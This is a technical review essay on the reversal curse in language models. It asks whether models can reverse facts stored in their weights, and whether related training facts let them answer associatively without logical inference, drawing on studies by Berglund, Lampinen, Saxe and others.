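# Associative shortcuts in knowledge generalisation: how related training facts can stand in for logical inference

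## Facts learned in weights and the failure to reverse them

A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Its weights (or parameters) are the numbers that training adjusts, and any fact the model can reproduce without help from its prompt must come from them. How flexibly a model can use such facts is not obvious. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "birds include eagles" but never "eagles are a type of bird". After training, the model rates "eagles are a type of bird" well above "eagles are a type of fish". It may have reversed the trained sentence, or it may have relied on related facts. The training text probably also contained "eagles have wings" and many sentences connecting wings to birds, which could have linked eagles to birds without any reversal. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) raised this second possibility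 in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* to explain some of their own results.

Cases where one trained sentence is the only link between two names help to choose between the two explanations. Several groups have measured how often models can reverse the fact in such cases, and the rate is close to zero.

### How a fact gets into the weights

Most current language models learn by next-token prediction, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training runs through a text from left to right, and at each position it nudges the weights so that the token that really comes next becomes a little more probable given the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is then a product,

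$$p(x_1 \dots x_L) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid x_1 \dots x_{i-1}),$$

in which every factor depends only on what stands to the left. Pretraining does this on an enormous corpus. Finetuning does more of it afterwards, on a small set of texts that somebody has chosen. What a model stores this way is in-weights knowledge, as against in-context knowledge, which stands in the prompt.

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) uses a source entity, a relation and a target entity. In "birds include eagles", the source is "birds", the relation is "include" and the target is "eagles". The forward fact is the sentence in the direction used in training.

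Training on a forward fact "A is B" makes B more probable after a text that contains A. A question in the reverse direction depends on the probability of A after a text that contains B, and Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that the forward sentence does not directly reinforce this probability. For a simplified one-layer model, it has been proved to stay at the level of guessing. Bayes' theorem does not transfer the learning to the reverse direction, because applied to the model's own distribution it gives the probability that A came *before* B, while the question needs the probability that A comes *after* B.

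"A is B" is shorthand here for any statement whose converse follows from it. "Eagles are birds" does not imply "birds are eagles", so a model that doesn't draw that conclusion has not made an error.

A fair test has to keep the reverse of each tested fact out of training, because otherwise the model could answer correctly from recall. Coda-Forno and colleagues train the model on most facts in both directions, so that the training data contain evidence that the relation can be reversed. For the remaining facts, they train it on only the forward direction and then test the reverse.

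With facts about the real world, nobody can be sure that the training data lacks the reversed statement. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities and got an answer 79% of the time. When given the parent and asked for the child, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Berglund and colleagues treated this result as only suggestive. Some of the 33% may come from web pages that put the parent first, and some of the failures may come from finetuning that discourages GPT-4 from giving out personal information. They also noted in a post about the paper that other prompts sometimes got the right answer on the Tom Cruise example.

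Researchers use invented entities, either made-up celebrities or nonsense words ("femp are more dangerous than glon"), and test the model before finetuning to confirm that it scores at chance. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the invented celebrity names with nonsense names, their model did markedly worse even with all the facts in its prompt, so a low score on nonsense words partly reflects difficulty with the words themselves.

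### Inverse relations and reversed order

The word "reversal" can mean either inverting the relation or swapping the order of the names, and the two are easy to confuse. If the trained sentence is "A is the father of B", the question "Who is the son of A?" inverts the relation but keeps the trained order, because A is given and B is the answer. "Who is the father of B?" uses the trained relation with the order swapped, so B is given and A is the answer.

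In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this distinction by training small GPT-2-style models from scratch on text about made-up families. For most families, the text included both "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A"; for the test families, it included only one of the two. Under good training settings, the models correctly answered questions like "Who is the son of A?" about the test families more than 95% of the time. They did far worse on questions that swapped the order of the names.

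Repeating the comparison on symmetric relations such as "friend" ruled out failure to grasp the inverse relation as part of the explanation. If A is a friend of B, then B is a friend of A, and the relation word stays the same, so there is no inverse for the model to miss. The gap between the two orders was still about as large. It nearly disappeared for people's jobs, where the training text used both orders ("chef is the job of A", "A's job is chef").

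An earlier experiment on a larger, pretrained model points the same way. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training*, finetuned copies of LLaMA-7B on 1,513 real parent–child pairs, each copy on a single phrasing, and then put the same eight questions to every copy. These are the accuracies for two of the phrasings and four of the questions:

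| Order of names in the question | Relation word in the question | Trained on "A's father is B" | Trained on "B's child is A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | As trained | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| As trained | Inverse | 92.5% | 98.2% |
| Reversed | As trained | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Reversed | Inverse | 6.2% | 1.3% |

Changing the relation word lowered accuracy by a few points, while changing the order lowered it by about ninety. The relation word mattered more for the copy trained on "A is B's child", which scored 79% on "Who is A's father?" and 63% on a rewording of it. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the fact that "child" doesn't indicate whether the parent is a father or a mother. No reversed question scored above 10%, and a few of the correct answers to these questions may come from pretraining, since the people are real celebrities.

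In the eagle example, going from "birds include eagles" to "eagles are a type of bird" both inverts the relation and swaps the order of the entities. This evidence suggests that handling the inverse wording is the easier part. A high score on questions like "Who is the son of A?" is weak evidence that a model can get from the second entity back to the first, which is what most of the literature means by "reversal".

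### The reversal curse on invented celebrities

The standard baseline for isolated facts comes from Berglund and colleagues, who also named the failure. They had GPT-4 write names and descriptions of fictitious people, paired them at random, and split the pairs into three groups of thirty. One group appeared in training only with the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'"). Another appeared only with the description first ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne"). The third appeared in both orders, in separate documents, as a hint to the model that such facts hold in both directions. With thirty paraphrases per fact and order, the training set had 3,600 short documents. They finetuned Llama-7b and GPT-3 models of four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on these documents. They then tested the models with unseen phrasings.

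When the prompt followed the trained order, the largest GPT-3 model produced the right name from a description 96.7% of the time and the right description from a name 50.0% of the time (a long description is harder to match exactly). When the prompt reversed that order, it produced the right name 0.0% of the time and the right description 0.1% of the time.

Zero accuracy does not show that the model learned no link from description to name. A faint link might raise the probability of the right name from one in a million to one in a thousand, and the model would still never produce it. Berglund and colleagues therefore also compared the log-probability of the right name with that of a random name from the finetuning set. They found no statistically significant difference in any of twelve runs, three at each model size. This result matters more for the eagle question than the accuracy does,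 because even a bare association between description and name, without any logical inference, should have made the right name more likely, and there was no sign of this for isolated facts.

(In eleven of the twelve runs the right name was on average slightly *less* likely than the random one. This probably means little. The runs share the same thirty names, and the random names may have included some that training had presented as answers, which would be enough to tip the average.)

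A smaller experiment in the same paper avoids that concern by holding the name fixed and varying the description. If training had linked the two, the name should be easier to predict after its own description than after somebody else's. For Llama-7b it was no easier. But this experiment used prompt tuning, which learns a prefix for the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it is only indirect evidence about facts stored in weights.

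The failure persisted across sweeps of learning rate and batch size, a larger dataset of 40,000 documents, and a switch from descriptions to instructions. In the instruction version, Llama-1 models of three sizes were trained on rules such as "Answer with X when you see Y". Accuracy was above 80% when the instruction gave the question before the answer, as in the test, and below 7% when it gave the answer first.

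When Berglund and colleagues put the fact in the prompt, along with three worked examples, GPT-3 reversed it nearly every time, and the smallest model's worst score was 96.67%. The failure to reverse facts learned in weights therefore doesn't come from an inability to reverse a sentence. But the test is easy, because the prompt contains only a handful of names and a model could pass by copying the most recent one.

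### The replication on Gemini 1.5 Flash

Lampinen and colleagues made the in-context side of the comparison much harder. They used the same celebrity data and a newer model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one condition they finetuned the model on the facts. In the other they left its weights unchanged and put the entire dataset into the prompt, so the model had to find the right person among many. In both conditions, they tested whether the model, given a description, rated the right name as more probable than three wrong ones. The prompt did not list the four names as options.

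With the facts in context, the model was nearly perfect. After finetuning it scored near zero.

A score near zero on a four-way choice is far below the 25% expected from guessing. The model scored this low because finetuning had taught it to favour names that followed descriptions in training. The celebrities in the test had appeared only with the name first. Others had appeared in both orders, so the model had also been trained to predict their names from descriptions. Lampinen and colleagues observed that the finetuned model always ranked these names above the right one, whatever description it was completing.

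A bias that strong would outweigh a weak link between a description and its name, so the near-zero score alone doesn't show whether the link is missing or just too weak to overcome the bias. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, partly addressed this problem on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They added training examples in which the model had to output a random name from the dataset without a preceding description, so that every name had been a target at some point. Finetuning still failed on the reversals, even with sixteen attempts per question, and putting the facts in context still worked best.

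Practice at producing the name is therefore not enough. The model seems to need practice at producing it *from the description*. Coda-Forno and colleagues have the most direct evidence for this. Their Gemma-3 4B, finetuned with ordinary next-token prediction, also scored near 0% on reversals. When they placed a copy of each training sentence with some words blanked out before the full sentence, accuracy on the celebrity data rose to 45%. It fell back to 0% when they never blanked out the first entity.

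The failure occurs in more than one family of models, and with facts about more than just celebrities. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports near-zero reversal for a 1-billion-parameter model trained only on forward facts. In *RECALL* (2025), a small transformer that had seen half of a set of inverse facts scored 0 on the other half. The most recent model in this group, Gemini 2.5 Flash, dates from 2025.

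Whether a model appears able to reverse a fact depends partly on the question format. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), Lin, Fu and colleagues finetuned several Llama, Vicuna and Mistral models on the celebrity facts and tested them with both open questions and multiple-choice questions that listed four options in the prompt. On name-first facts, LLaMA2-7B-chat scored 0.3 out of 100 when it had to supply the name for a description, and 64.8% when it could choose the name from the list. One explanation is that the listed names let the model recall each person's description, which is the direction it learned, and pick the name that fits. The results for description-first facts support this explanation. The model learned those facts from description to name, so it could not work from the listed names, and it scored about 27% on multiple-choice versions of questions it answered almost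 perfectly without options. Because listing the options turns a reversal into forward recall, it matters that Lampinen and colleagues kept them out of the prompt.

In all these experiments, each invented celebrity has one description and appears in no other fact. Ordinary facts are more connected, as are those in another dataset from the study by Lampinen and colleagues, a made-up knowledge base in which every category has a parent, properties of its own and properties it inherits. When they finetuned the same Gemini 1.5 Flash on this dataset, the model got reversals right more often than chance. Next-token prediction trains one direction in a knowledge base just as it does in a list of celebrities, so the improvement must have come from the other facts.

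## What an associative route to an answer is

Other facts can help with a reversal by jointly implying the answer. They can also make the right answer look likely without implying it, which Lampinen and colleagues describe as supporting it "associatively if not logically".

Supporting facts are the trained statements, other than the forward fact, that connect the entities in a question. A model takes the associative route when it reaches an answer through similarity or co-occurrence that the supporting facts have created, without applying the logical relation. In the eagle example, training on statements such as "eagles have wings", "robins have wings" and "eagles have feathers" might push the model towards similar internal representations of eagles and robins. Training also teaches it to continue "robins are a type of" with "bird". Because of the similarity, the model would then tend to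 continue "eagles are a type of" the same way, without using the forward fact, "birds include eagles".

### Other ways to reach the same answer

The simplest alternative is recall. If the training text contains "the eagle is a kind of bird", the model only has to recognise a rewording of it. Lampinen and colleagues use reworded facts, stated in the same direction as in training, to check that the model has learned the material at all.

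On the rule route, the model applies a general property of the relation to the forward fact. Here, "X include Y" means the same as "Y are a type of X" for any X and Y. The only fact about eagles that the rule needs is "birds include eagles", so it would work just as well for an animal that the training text mentions only once.

A model could also validly deduce the answer without the forward fact. "Eagles are raptors" and "raptors are birds" together imply that eagles are birds. So do "eagles have feathers" and "only birds have feathers". Like association, these deductions would still work without "birds include eagles" in the training set. A model that answers without the forward fact is therefore not necessarily associating. It is associating only if the facts it used do not guarantee the answer.

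Nothing stops a model from using several routes at once, since each can raise the probability of the word "bird" a little.

### Why shared wings prove nothing

"Eagles have wings, birds have wings, so eagles are birds" has true premises and a true conclusion, but the conclusion doesn't follow. If bats replace eagles, the premises stay true but the conclusion becomes false. Logicians call this the fallacy of the undistributed middle. Neither premise covers all winged things, so eagles and birds could be two separate groups of them. The argument would need the premise "only birds have wings", which is false.

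As a guess it is often right. If most of the winged animals in a text are birds, wings are evidence that an animal is a bird, and feathers are better evidence still. (Counted by species the guess would be terrible, because most winged species are insects. It works for the animals that people tend to put in examples.)

Association can also work through the pattern of the words. Lampinen and colleagues note that finetuning on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" might make "All X include Z" more likely simply because the words fit the pattern. That conclusion happens to be valid, but the same pattern with "some" in place of "all" leads to an invalid one.

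### A worked example

Suppose a training set contains only the following facts. Robins and sparrows have wings and feathers and are birds. Dogs and cats have fur and legs and are mammals. Eagles have wings and feathers, and bats have wings and fur. The set includes the forward facts "birds include eagles" and "mammals include bats", but no sentence that starts with eagles or bats and gives their category.

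A purely associative scorer could work as follows. The similarity of two animals is the number of features they share, divided by two. The score of a category $C$ for a new animal $x$ is the sum of its similarities to the known members of $C$:

$$\text{score}(x, C) = \sum_{y \in C} \frac{\text{number of features shared by } x \text{ and } y}{2}$$

The eagle shares both its features with the robin and the sparrow, so "bird" scores 1 + 1 = 2. It shares nothing with the dog or the cat, so "mammal" scores 0. The bat shares wings with both birds and fur with both mammals, so each category scores ½ + ½ = 1.

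| Animal | Trained features | Bird score | Mammal score | Answer from inverting the forward fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle | wings, feathers | 2 | 0 | bird |
| Bat | wings, fur | 1 | 1 | mammal |
| Eagle, features removed | none | 0 | 0 | bird |

The associative scorer and the rule give the same answer for the ordinary eagle, so a correct answer can't show which of them produced it. For the bat, the scorer can only guess at random, but any model that can invert "mammals include bats" can derive the answer. Removing the eagle's features leaves the scorer with no basis for an answer but doesn't affect the rule.

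The last row resembles the failed reversals for the invented celebrities, who also have no supporting facts. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Latent learning* that a model applies knowledge stored in its weights only to the extent that the current task cues that knowledge "explicitly or associatively". They also expect training to create simple associations between inputs, questions and answers, which may sometimes be enough to answer a type of question that training never paired with that input. On this view, above-chance reversal in a rich knowledge base is unsurprising and is not evidence for the rule route.

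### From semantic cognition to linear networks

The idea is older than language models. Timothy Rogers and James McClelland set it out as a theory of human knowledge in their 2004 book *Semantic Cognition*, which Rogers and McClelland (2008), in *Précis of Semantic Cognition*, later summarised. They model knowledge of animals and plants with a neural network that learns to produce the properties of each item. The network has no stored tree of categories to consult. As it learns, its internal representations first separate animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally one item from another. What it concludes about an item depends on which other items it represents in a similar way. (McClelland is also a co-author of both papers by Lampinen and colleagues, and their made-up knowledge base follows the same tradition.)

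Why should a network learn in this order, and how far will it extend a new fact? Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, answered both questions exactly for a much simpler system, a linear network with one hidden layer. Each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, so the prediction is $\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$, where $x$ identifies an item and $\hat{y}$ lists its predicted properties. The training data form a matrix $M$ that records which properties go with which items. The singular value decomposition, a standard tool of linear algebra, splits this matrix into a sum of simple patterns, or modes:

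$$M = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha \, u^\alpha (v^\alpha)^\top$$

Each mode pairs a set of items $v^\alpha$ with a set of properties $u^\alpha$ that tend to occur together. In the animal–plant mode, for example, canary, salmon and "can move" have positive values, while oak, rose and "has roots" have negative values. The number $s_\alpha$ measures how much of the data the mode accounts for.

If the weights start small and random and learning is gradual, the network's own strength in each mode, $a_\alpha(t)$, follows an S-shaped curve from a tiny starting value $a_\alpha^0$ up to $s_\alpha$:

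$$a_\alpha(t) = \frac{s_\alpha e^{2 s_\alpha t/\tau}}{e^{2 s_\alpha t/\tau} - 1 + s_\alpha/a_\alpha^0}$$

Here $\tau$ is a time constant that depends on the learning rate. The time needed to learn a mode is roughly proportional to $1/s_\alpha$, so the network learns a distinction twice as strong in about half the time. In hierarchical data the broad distinctions are stronger, which explains why the network separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish.

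Next, suppose that the trained network learns one new fact, "a pine has property x", by changing only the weights that lead from the hidden layer to the new property. Saxe and colleagues showed that it will then attribute the property to any other item $j$ with strength

$$\hat{y} = \frac{h_j^\top h_i}{\lVert h_i \rVert^2},$$

where $h_i$ is the hidden representation of the pine and $h_j$ that of the other item. The result is 1 for the pine itself and close to 0 for an item with an unrelated representation.

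The similarity in the eagle example is this formula with a bare list of features in place of the hidden representation. Every animal in the example has two features, so the denominator is 2, and the numerator counts the features that two animals share. "Is a bird" takes the place of property x. (The toy score adds up the contributions of robins and sparrows, which a network that had learned "bird" for both would not do, but the ranking comes out the same.)

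An equation of the same form covers a new item with a familiar property. If the network learns that an unknown creature called a blick can move, it will also attribute to the blick other properties that it represents much like "can move". This gives the network a second path from "eagle" to "bird". The first path goes through other animals that resemble eagles, and the second goes through the tendency of having wings and being a bird to occur together.

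The same mathematics predicts characteristic errors. At one stage of training, the network begins to predict that salmon can fly, even though the data never pair the two. It has learned to distinguish animals from plants but not yet birds from fish, so it partly extends the canary's ability to fly to the salmon. The error fades once the network learns the finer distinction.

It also suggests that a few supporting facts may not be enough. Saxe and colleagues considered a category of $K_o$ items that tend to share $K_f$ features, hidden in a noisy collection of $N_o$ items and $N_f$ features. The network learns the category only if its coherence

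$$\mathcal{C} = \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \cdot \frac{K_o K_f}{\sqrt{N_o N_f}}$$

is greater than 1, where $p$ is the probability that a member has one of the category's features and $q$ is the background rate of features. With 1,000 items, 1,600 features and a first factor of 1, the product $K_o K_f$ has to exceed about 1,265. A category of 40 items with 40 shared features passes, and one of 30 with 30 does not. Nobody should apply these numbers to a language model directly, but a threshold of this kind would mean that scattered supporting facts sometimes create no associative route at all.

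### Similarity at work in language models

Linear networks are very different from transformers, the type of network behind current language models. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the theory carries over. The researchers invented eight entities and arranged them in a tree with three levels of branching. Each entity inherits six properties, two from each level above it, so the closest pairs share all six, more distant relatives share four and the most distant share two. The names and properties are nonsense words, and each training sentence pairs an entity with a property ("bisder gruffles deakly") without naming a category. The researchers continued pretraining two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo 2, on text in which these sentences made up about 2–4% of the tokens.

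They then gave one entity an extra property that they did not give to its closest relative, and gave six more distant entities a different extra property each. After training, the models rated the first entity's property as more probable for the close relative than the properties of the six distant entities. The training text doesn't imply that the relative has this property, just as "robins have sesamoid bones" doesn't imply that sparrows do. No rule or deduction could have produced the preference, so it is unusually clear evidence that next-token training creates an associative route.

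In a control run, the researchers left out the shared properties and kept the extra ones. The preference for the close relative disappeared, as in the last row of the eagle table.

The models' internal representations also fitted the theory. The more levels of the tree two entities shared, the more similar their representations became. A clustering algorithm recovered the whole tree from OLMo 2 1B and nearly all of it from Pythia 160M, but it could not do so before the models were trained on the invented facts. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, argue that the hierarchies language models form for natural concepts have a similar origin.

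The preference for the close relative shrank with model size when the amount of invented text stayed the same, both across Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and from OLMo 2 1B to 7B. Sobotka and colleagues suspect that larger models memorise each fact separately before there is pressure to group the entities, and larger Pythia models did memorise faster. But each model also kept the learning rate of its original training run, so size may not be the only cause. For that reason, and because larger models get more data in practice, I would not conclude that the associative route is unimportant in today's much larger models. More pretraining on ordinary text before training on the invented facts strengthened the preference.

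### When similarity and category membership disagree

The invented entities had no category names, so a model could rely only on similarity. With real categories, a model that knows that penguins are birds could rely on that fact alone. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) measured how much similarity still matters in that case in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*. They asked models questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" "Daxable" is a nonsense word, so a model can only use the relation between the two nouns. A model that applied category membership as a rule would answer yes for every kind of bird and no for everything else, including things that closely resemble birds.

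The questions paired categories with members and non-members, with 2,016 pairs of each kind. Half of the non-members were the items most similar to the category, and half were the least similar. The main similarity measure came from people's choices of the odd one out among three objects. By this measure, bees (0.92) are more similar to the bird category than pelicans (0.90) or penguins (0.82) are.

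Rodriguez and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models, none of them newer than 2024. These are the results with the similarity measure based on people's choices:

| Model | Answers that follow category membership | Correlation of "yes" with similarity | Swap accuracy, all kinds of pairs | Swap accuracy, conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 79% | 0.59 | 80% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 0.62 | 83% | 65% |
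| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0.68 | 80% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85% | 0.65 | 85% | 67% |

Guessing would give 50% in the first column of results. The models clearly use category membership. On average they leaned towards "yes" for members, whether or not they were similar to the category. They also leaned further towards "yes" when similarity was high. For similar non-members, the average usually stayed below the halfway mark, though Llama 3 8B's was above it.

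The correlations somewhat overstate the role of similarity. Members tend to be more similar to their category than non-members are, so a model that used only membership would still show a positive correlation. With another similarity measure, based on how words are used in text, the correlations were only 0.26 to 0.42.

The last two columns come from an experiment on the models' internal activity, which avoids this problem. Rodriguez and colleagues looked for a component of the activity that carries the judgement "B is a kind of A". They ran a model on one question, copied the component into its run on another question, and checked whether the answer changed as it should. For example, copying from a member pair into a non-member pair should turn "no" into "yes". They located the component using pairs of all kinds, then tested it only on conflicting pairs, which are members that are unlike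 their category and non-members that are like it. Accuracy fell by 17 or 18 points, compared with only 3 to 5 with the text-based measure. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models represent membership and similarity in an entangled form. The result might also come from two distinct signals that the method failed to separate, but in either case accuracy should have fallen less if the component carried only membership.

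People show a similar effect. In psychologist Steven Sloman's 1998 experiments, participants extended a new property from birds to robins more readily than from birds to penguins, even though they agreed that both are birds. Sloman concluded that people may be computing similarity instead of consulting a stored taxonomy. But the experiments didn't include animals that aren't birds, such as bats, so they can't rule out that people use category membership to decide whether a property carries over and similarity to decide how confident to be.

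### Is reasoning anything more than association?

One could object that there is no real distinction between association and inference. A language model learns only from which words appear in which contexts, so in some sense all its answers come from association. Networks like those of Rogers and McClelland behave as if they stored a taxonomy, though they don't. Perhaps reasoning, in people as well as in models, is just a sufficiently rich set of associations.

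Rodriguez and colleagues accept that anything a language model learns comes from the statistics of text, but they think this description may be too simple. "Hot" and "cold", "car" and "wheel", "dog" and "bone", and "robin" and "bird" all occur in related contexts, yet only a pair like "robin" and "bird" justifies inferring that one thing shares a property of the other. A model that treats this kind of pair differently from the rest has learned more than which words go together.

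I think the objection is right about where the abilities come from, but the two routes still differ in what an answer depends on. If training has produced weights that turn any "X include Y" into "Y are a type of X", the model applies a rule, even if that rule is made up of many associations. Such a model's answer that bats are mammals depends on the sentence "mammals include bats". In a model that relies on resemblance, bats are similar to both birds and mammals, and the sentence helps only if it changes what bats resemble.

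The bat is an exception only because of the features chosen for the example. If we add the facts that dogs, cats and bats give milk, the associative score becomes 2 for "mammal" and 1 for "bird". A correct answer about real bats is therefore weak evidence of logical inference, because ordinary text contains many facts that associate bats with mammals. The two routes give different answers only when the related facts about an animal, taken together, favour the wrong category.

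## Reversals inside a hierarchy of related facts

Gemini 1.5 Flash did better than chance at reversals on the semantic structure benchmark, a made-up knowledge base. Lampinen and colleagues copied its structure from the real world, where related categories tend to share properties. The related facts therefore usually favour the right answer, as they do for real bats, so a correct reversal is only weak evidence that the model inverted the fact. In *Latent learning*, the same group later tried to separate association from inversion by using wrong options that resemble the right one.

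### How the benchmark works

The benchmark covers 110 categories of animals and objects. Each category has between one and six properties of its own and inherits the properties of the categories above it. For example, mammals are warm-blooded and dogs are mammals, so dogs are warm-blooded. Lampinen and colleagues replaced every noun, adjective and verb with a short nonsense word, so that "dogs are a type of mammal" became "gruds are a type of abmes". Pretraining can't have taught Gemini anything about gruds, but the relations between the facts stay the same, so gruds share with other abmes whatever properties dogs share with other mammals.

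The training set consists of 2,200 documents of 4 to 20 sentences that loosely resemble Wikipedia articles, with some question-and-answer examples mixed in. Every fact that a test question depends on appears in at least one document, and some facts appear in several. There are four kinds of test, shown here with real words in place of the nonsense:

| Test | What training states | What the test asks |
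|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Dogs are a type of mammal | The same fact in the same direction, in other words |
| Reversal | Dogs are a type of mammal | Mammals include dogs |
| Syllogism | Dogs are mammals; mammals are warm-blooded | Dogs are warm-blooded |
| Category holdout | Dogs are mammals, and nothing else about dogs | Everything about dogs that follows from this |

The category holdouts overlap with the syllogisms, but they leave the model with far fewer other cues about the category in question.

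In these tests, as in the celebrity test, the model succeeds if it assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to any of three wrong ones. The model doesn't write an answer, and the prompt doesn't list the options.

Each wrong option (distractor) uses a property that is true of something else in the knowledge base. If the right answer is "gruds are rony" (dogs are warm-blooded), a distractor might be "gruds are zept", because the knowledge base also contains "telk are zept". The model has therefore often seen "zept" after "are", and if it has only learned which words fit that position, it can't tell the two options apart.

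This rule for choosing distractors blocks the crudest shortcut, but a model can still answer by association because a distractor doesn't have to resemble the right answer. For "mammals include ...", a distractor could be a kind of chair. A model that has learned only that dogs are more like cats than chairs are would reject it, even if it had never read that dogs are mammals.

### What finetuning achieved

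After finetuning on these documents, Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the right reversal more often than chance. It did better still when Lampinen and colleagues put the documents in the prompt instead of finetuning on them. The advantage of prompting was largest for reversals and syllogisms, but there was a smaller one even for rephrasings, so finetuning had not made the trained facts fully available in new wording. Some failed reversals may therefore come from facts that the model had learned poorly.

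The category holdouts were hard for the model under both conditions, and putting the documents in the prompt barely helped.

The reversal score averages over different kinds of relation. Some questions reverse category membership, as in the table. Others reverse the possession of a property, for instance by going from "dogs are warm-blooded" to a statement that starts from warm-blooded things. The published error bars measure how much results differ between these kinds of question, not how much they would vary between repeated training runs. An above-chance average therefore doesn't necessarily mean an above-chance score on questions like the one about eagles.

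The experiments used only Gemini models, and the results depended on model size. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, finetuning worked better than prompting on some tests, including the syllogisms. Lampinen and colleagues think it reasonable to extrapolate to other models because other groups have found both the reversal curse and successful in-context reversal in several of them. That argument is weaker for the above-chance reversals inside a hierarchy because that finding was new.

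### The same hierarchy with 64 options

For *Latent learning*, Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on the benchmark alone, so the models had no prior knowledge of what "include" or "are a type of" means. To provide enough training data, the researchers added nine copies of the hierarchy to the original, for a total of 1,100 entities, and generated 11,000 documents. They also raised the number of answer options from 4 to 64, so random guessing would score 1.6% on average instead of 25%.

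They then made two versions of the test. In the version with strong associative cues, a model can pick the answer by using features that tend to go together. Their example is a model that has never read that eagles have wings, but has read that birds do and associates eagles with birds. In the version with reduced cues, the test items and the distractors come from the same branch of the hierarchy, so the options share most of their associations.

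With strong cues, the models generalised fairly well to reversals and the other held-out questions. With reduced cues, performance dropped.

The same study also has a contrasting dataset, called simple reversals, with many connections but no hierarchy. It has 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with an inverse (such as "meeker than" for "fiercer than"). Each entity has one target per relation, which makes 20,000 forward facts. The training data included all of these facts and 19,800 of their reversals, and the remaining 200 reversals were used for testing. One in eight training examples put a fact and its reversal side by side.

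The models scored close to zero on the 200 held-out reversals, even though they could recall the forward facts and reverse a fact given in the prompt, the two abilities that a reversal seems to need.

This result narrows down what the hierarchy contributes. An entity in the simple dataset is the source of 20 facts and, on average, the target of 20 more, so it is anything but isolated. But the dataset has no categories whose members share properties, and what a model learns about one entity tells it little about another. That fits the theory of Saxe and colleagues, in which facts spread only between items with similar representations. A large number of connections is no substitute for a pattern among them. (The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the learning rate was much higher for the hierarchy, 0.002 against 0.00003.)

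The failure is not limited to reversals. Another dataset in the study consists of 4,096 codebooks, each mapping 40 input symbols to output symbols. For some codebooks, certain pairs appeared in the definition but never in the encoding exercises. The models could recite the definition, and they could encode with those pairs when the definition was in the prompt, but they scored near zero without it. Nothing in the design suggests that one codebook predicts another, so similarity would not have helped here either.

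### The argument for association

These results support an argument in five steps:

1. Models trained on isolated facts do not reverse them.
2. Models trained on facts in a hierarchy do reverse them, more often than chance.
3. A hierarchy contains supporting facts, which a list of isolated facts lacks.
4. Performance falls when associations no longer separate the right option from the wrong ones.
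5. Associations therefore account for at least part of the success in the hierarchy.

Lampinen and colleagues first proposed this cautiously, writing that Gemini's reversals "may be due to" other information in the training set. In *Latent learning*, after comparing the cues, they attribute the high scores more firmly to associative learning.

There is strong evidence from several model families that models fail on isolated facts, and Berglund and colleagues found no sign of a reverse link even in the probabilities. The benchmark clearly contains many supporting facts, and the nonsense taxonomy of Sobotka and colleagues shows that next-token training can turn shared properties into a preference for related answers. The comparisons in the argument are less secure, because the conclusion follows only if no other difference between the hierarchy and the isolated facts, or between the strong-cue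 and reduced-cue tests, could explain the scores.

### What else differs between the datasets

Gemini 1.5 Flash scored near zero on the invented celebrities and above chance on the hierarchy, with four options in both tests. Part of this gap is unrelated to supporting facts. The celebrity score was far below the 25% expected by chance because the model favoured names it had been trained to produce. In the hierarchy, each category name appears in many sentences and positions, so the model has been trained to produce all of them. Removing the bias against the right answer would by itself raise the score from near zero to around 25%, so supporting facts, or a rule, are needed to explain only the part above 25%.

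The documents also differ in length. The celebrity documents are single sentences, and each tested celebrity's name always comes before the description. The hierarchy documents run to 20 sentences. Suppose one mentions mammals in its second sentence and dogs in its fifth. Next-token training on it makes "dogs" somewhat more probable after text that contains "mammals", so the model would be trained on the reverse order even if no sentence states that mammals include dogs. Splitting the documents into single sentences would remove this effect, and when Lampinen and colleagues tried it, ordinary finetuning did worse on this benchmark. They didn't report the experiment as a test of this idea, and splitting has other effects, but the result is what one would expect if links between sentences had helped.

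Such links would still be associations, but they would come from words that appear in the same document, rather than from animals that share features, as in the eagle example.

The model might also have learned the rule that "X are a type of Y" and "Y include X" go together. Training contains evidence for this rule if the documents state enough other facts in both directions, and Zhu and colleagues found that even models with two or three layers abruptly start to apply such regularities to new entities once they have enough examples. However, their models still struggled when the question swapped the order of the names, and a 12-layer transformer did not learn to handle the swap from the 19,800 worked pairs in the simple reversals dataset.

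The celebrities have ordinary-looking names, while the hierarchy uses nonsense words, which make the task harder. Since this difference favours the celebrities, we can set it aside.

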